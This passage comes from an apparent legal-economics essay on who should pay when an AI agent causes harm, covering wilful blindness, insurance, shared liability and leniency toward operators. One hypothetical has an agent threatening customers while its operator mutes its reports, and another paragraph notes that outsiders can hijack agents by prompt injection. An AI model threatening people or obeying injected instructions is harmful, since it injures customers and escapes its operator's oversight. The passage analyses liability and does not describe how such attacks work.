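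Operators could meet such conditions only on paper. A vendor could sell a file of 500 prohibitions that nobody reads, and an employee could open every report without reading it. A court would have to check whether the limits fitted the job and whether anything enforced them. It would also have to tolerate the absence of some rules that nobody thought of. Otherwise the excuse would never cover an unforeseeable act, which is where an honest operator most needs it.

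The law treats someone who is wilfully blind to a fact much as if he knew it. Under the US Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, a person is wilfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoids learning it. An operator who learns that his agent has begun threatening customers, and mutes its reports so that he won't see the next threat, might meet this test. The log would help to prove it, because it would show the first report and when he muted the rest.

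The doctrine of wilful blindness doesn't cover the ordinary careless operator. An operator who never checked has no particular belief about what he would have found, and in the model above the chance of harm is only 6% even without care. The instruction "dont ask me" is therefore weak evidence of wilful blindness if the operator gives it on the first day, when nothing has gone wrong, but it would be much stronger evidence after a complaint.

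### Insurance and shared liability

None of these rules changes much for the operator with $2,000. Insurance could help, because the insurer would pay the full $10,000 and charge for the risk. If the premium equaled the expected loss, he would pay $600 a year without care and $400 with it ($100 for the premium and $300 for the care), so care would again be cheaper.

This works only if the insurer can tell careful customers from careless ones. If everybody pays the same premium, the operator saves $300 by skipping care, just as he would with a full excuse. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, reaches a related result about professional firms that use AI. In his model, a firm promises to pay damages to convince clients that its staff can still catch the machine's mistakes. Inspections by an insurer widen the range of jobs for which one such promise separates skilled firms from unskilled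 ones, but extra cover without inspections does not. Bauer works for a compliance company, which presumably benefits when insurers inspect, but the reasoning is standard insurance economics.

An insurer can require logs, narrow tokens and human approval as conditions of cover, and can check them more often than any court. But the operator with $2,000 has no reason to buy a policy, because he expects to lose only $120 without one. The law would have to require cover, as it does for drivers, at least for agents that can do serious damage. Insurers would also have to offer it. Bauer reports that specialised AI policies with limits of at least $10 million appeared in 2025 and 2026, while some general liability policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026.

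Someone else with money could also share the liability. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for those who offer or use generative AI without reasonable care. The victim could then collect the whole award from any one of them. If a company bears 1% of the fault for a $100,000 loss, a penniless user 98% and the victim 1%, the victim could collect $99,000 from the company.

Such a rule would give a model provider or an agent vendor a reason to make its customers careful. Suppose a vendor has to pay the $8,000 that our operator can't. If the operator takes care, the vendor's expected bill falls from $480 to $80. The operator needs a discount of just over $200 to make care worthwhile, so the vendor can offer $250 and both are better off. The vendor could tie the discount to settings it controls, such as logging and approval prompts. But it might refuse small customers altogether,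 and there may be no vendor to share the bill if somebody runs a free model on his own computer.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, suggest that each risk should fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control it. They would make the agent's provider responsible for acts outside the authorised scope and for failing to keep required logs, and they mention insurance, bonds and escrow to back this up. Account holders would be responsible for fraudulent instructions, for knowingly authorising a malicious agent, and for knowingly overriding required warnings. This list omits the account holder who sets a vague goal and reads nothing. If courts adopted it as it stands, a careless operator could still avoid liability by proving that he had not approved the action, and the provider would bear the loss.

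### The case for leniency

Harsh rules also punish people who did nothing wrong. An operator can give his agent a clear instruction and still see the agent violate it. He can't inspect the model, though its maker can. Because models differ so widely, much of the risk depends on which one he chooses, and most buyers choose with little information.

The cost of precautions matters more to small users than to companies. A student whose agent does a job worth $50 will not spend $300 on precautions. If the agent has a 6% chance of causing $10,000 of harm, he shouldn't run it. But many small jobs carry much less risk, and requiring the same logs and limits for all of them would stop harmless uses without preventing much harm. The conditions for excusing an operator should therefore be stricter when the agent is able to do more.

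The strongest reason for leniency toward operators is that outsiders can manipulate their agents. Nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so if operators had to pay for every successful attack, an enemy could use one to ruin an operator. The attacker is the one who intended the harm, though the victim may never find him.

Some of this leniency doesn't weaken the incentive to take care. In the model, 1% of jobs go wrong even with care. Suppose the law excused every operator, careful or not, for that 1% and made him pay only for harm that care would have prevented. He would pay $300 with care and $500 (5% of $10,000) without it. Care would still save him $200, as much as under strict liability. Excusing him for an attack that no reasonable precaution could have stopped therefore doesn't reward carelessness, but excusing him for an attack through a control page he had left open to the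 internet does.

A court applying such a rule has to know how the harm came about. It needs the log of what the agent read, the token's scope and the operator's instructions, which are largely the same records that would prove non-approval. Whether the operator ordered the attack would still matter for punishment, since carelessness deserves less punishment than ordering an attack. In deciding whether the operator should compensate the victim, the court would use the records mainly to assess his precautions.
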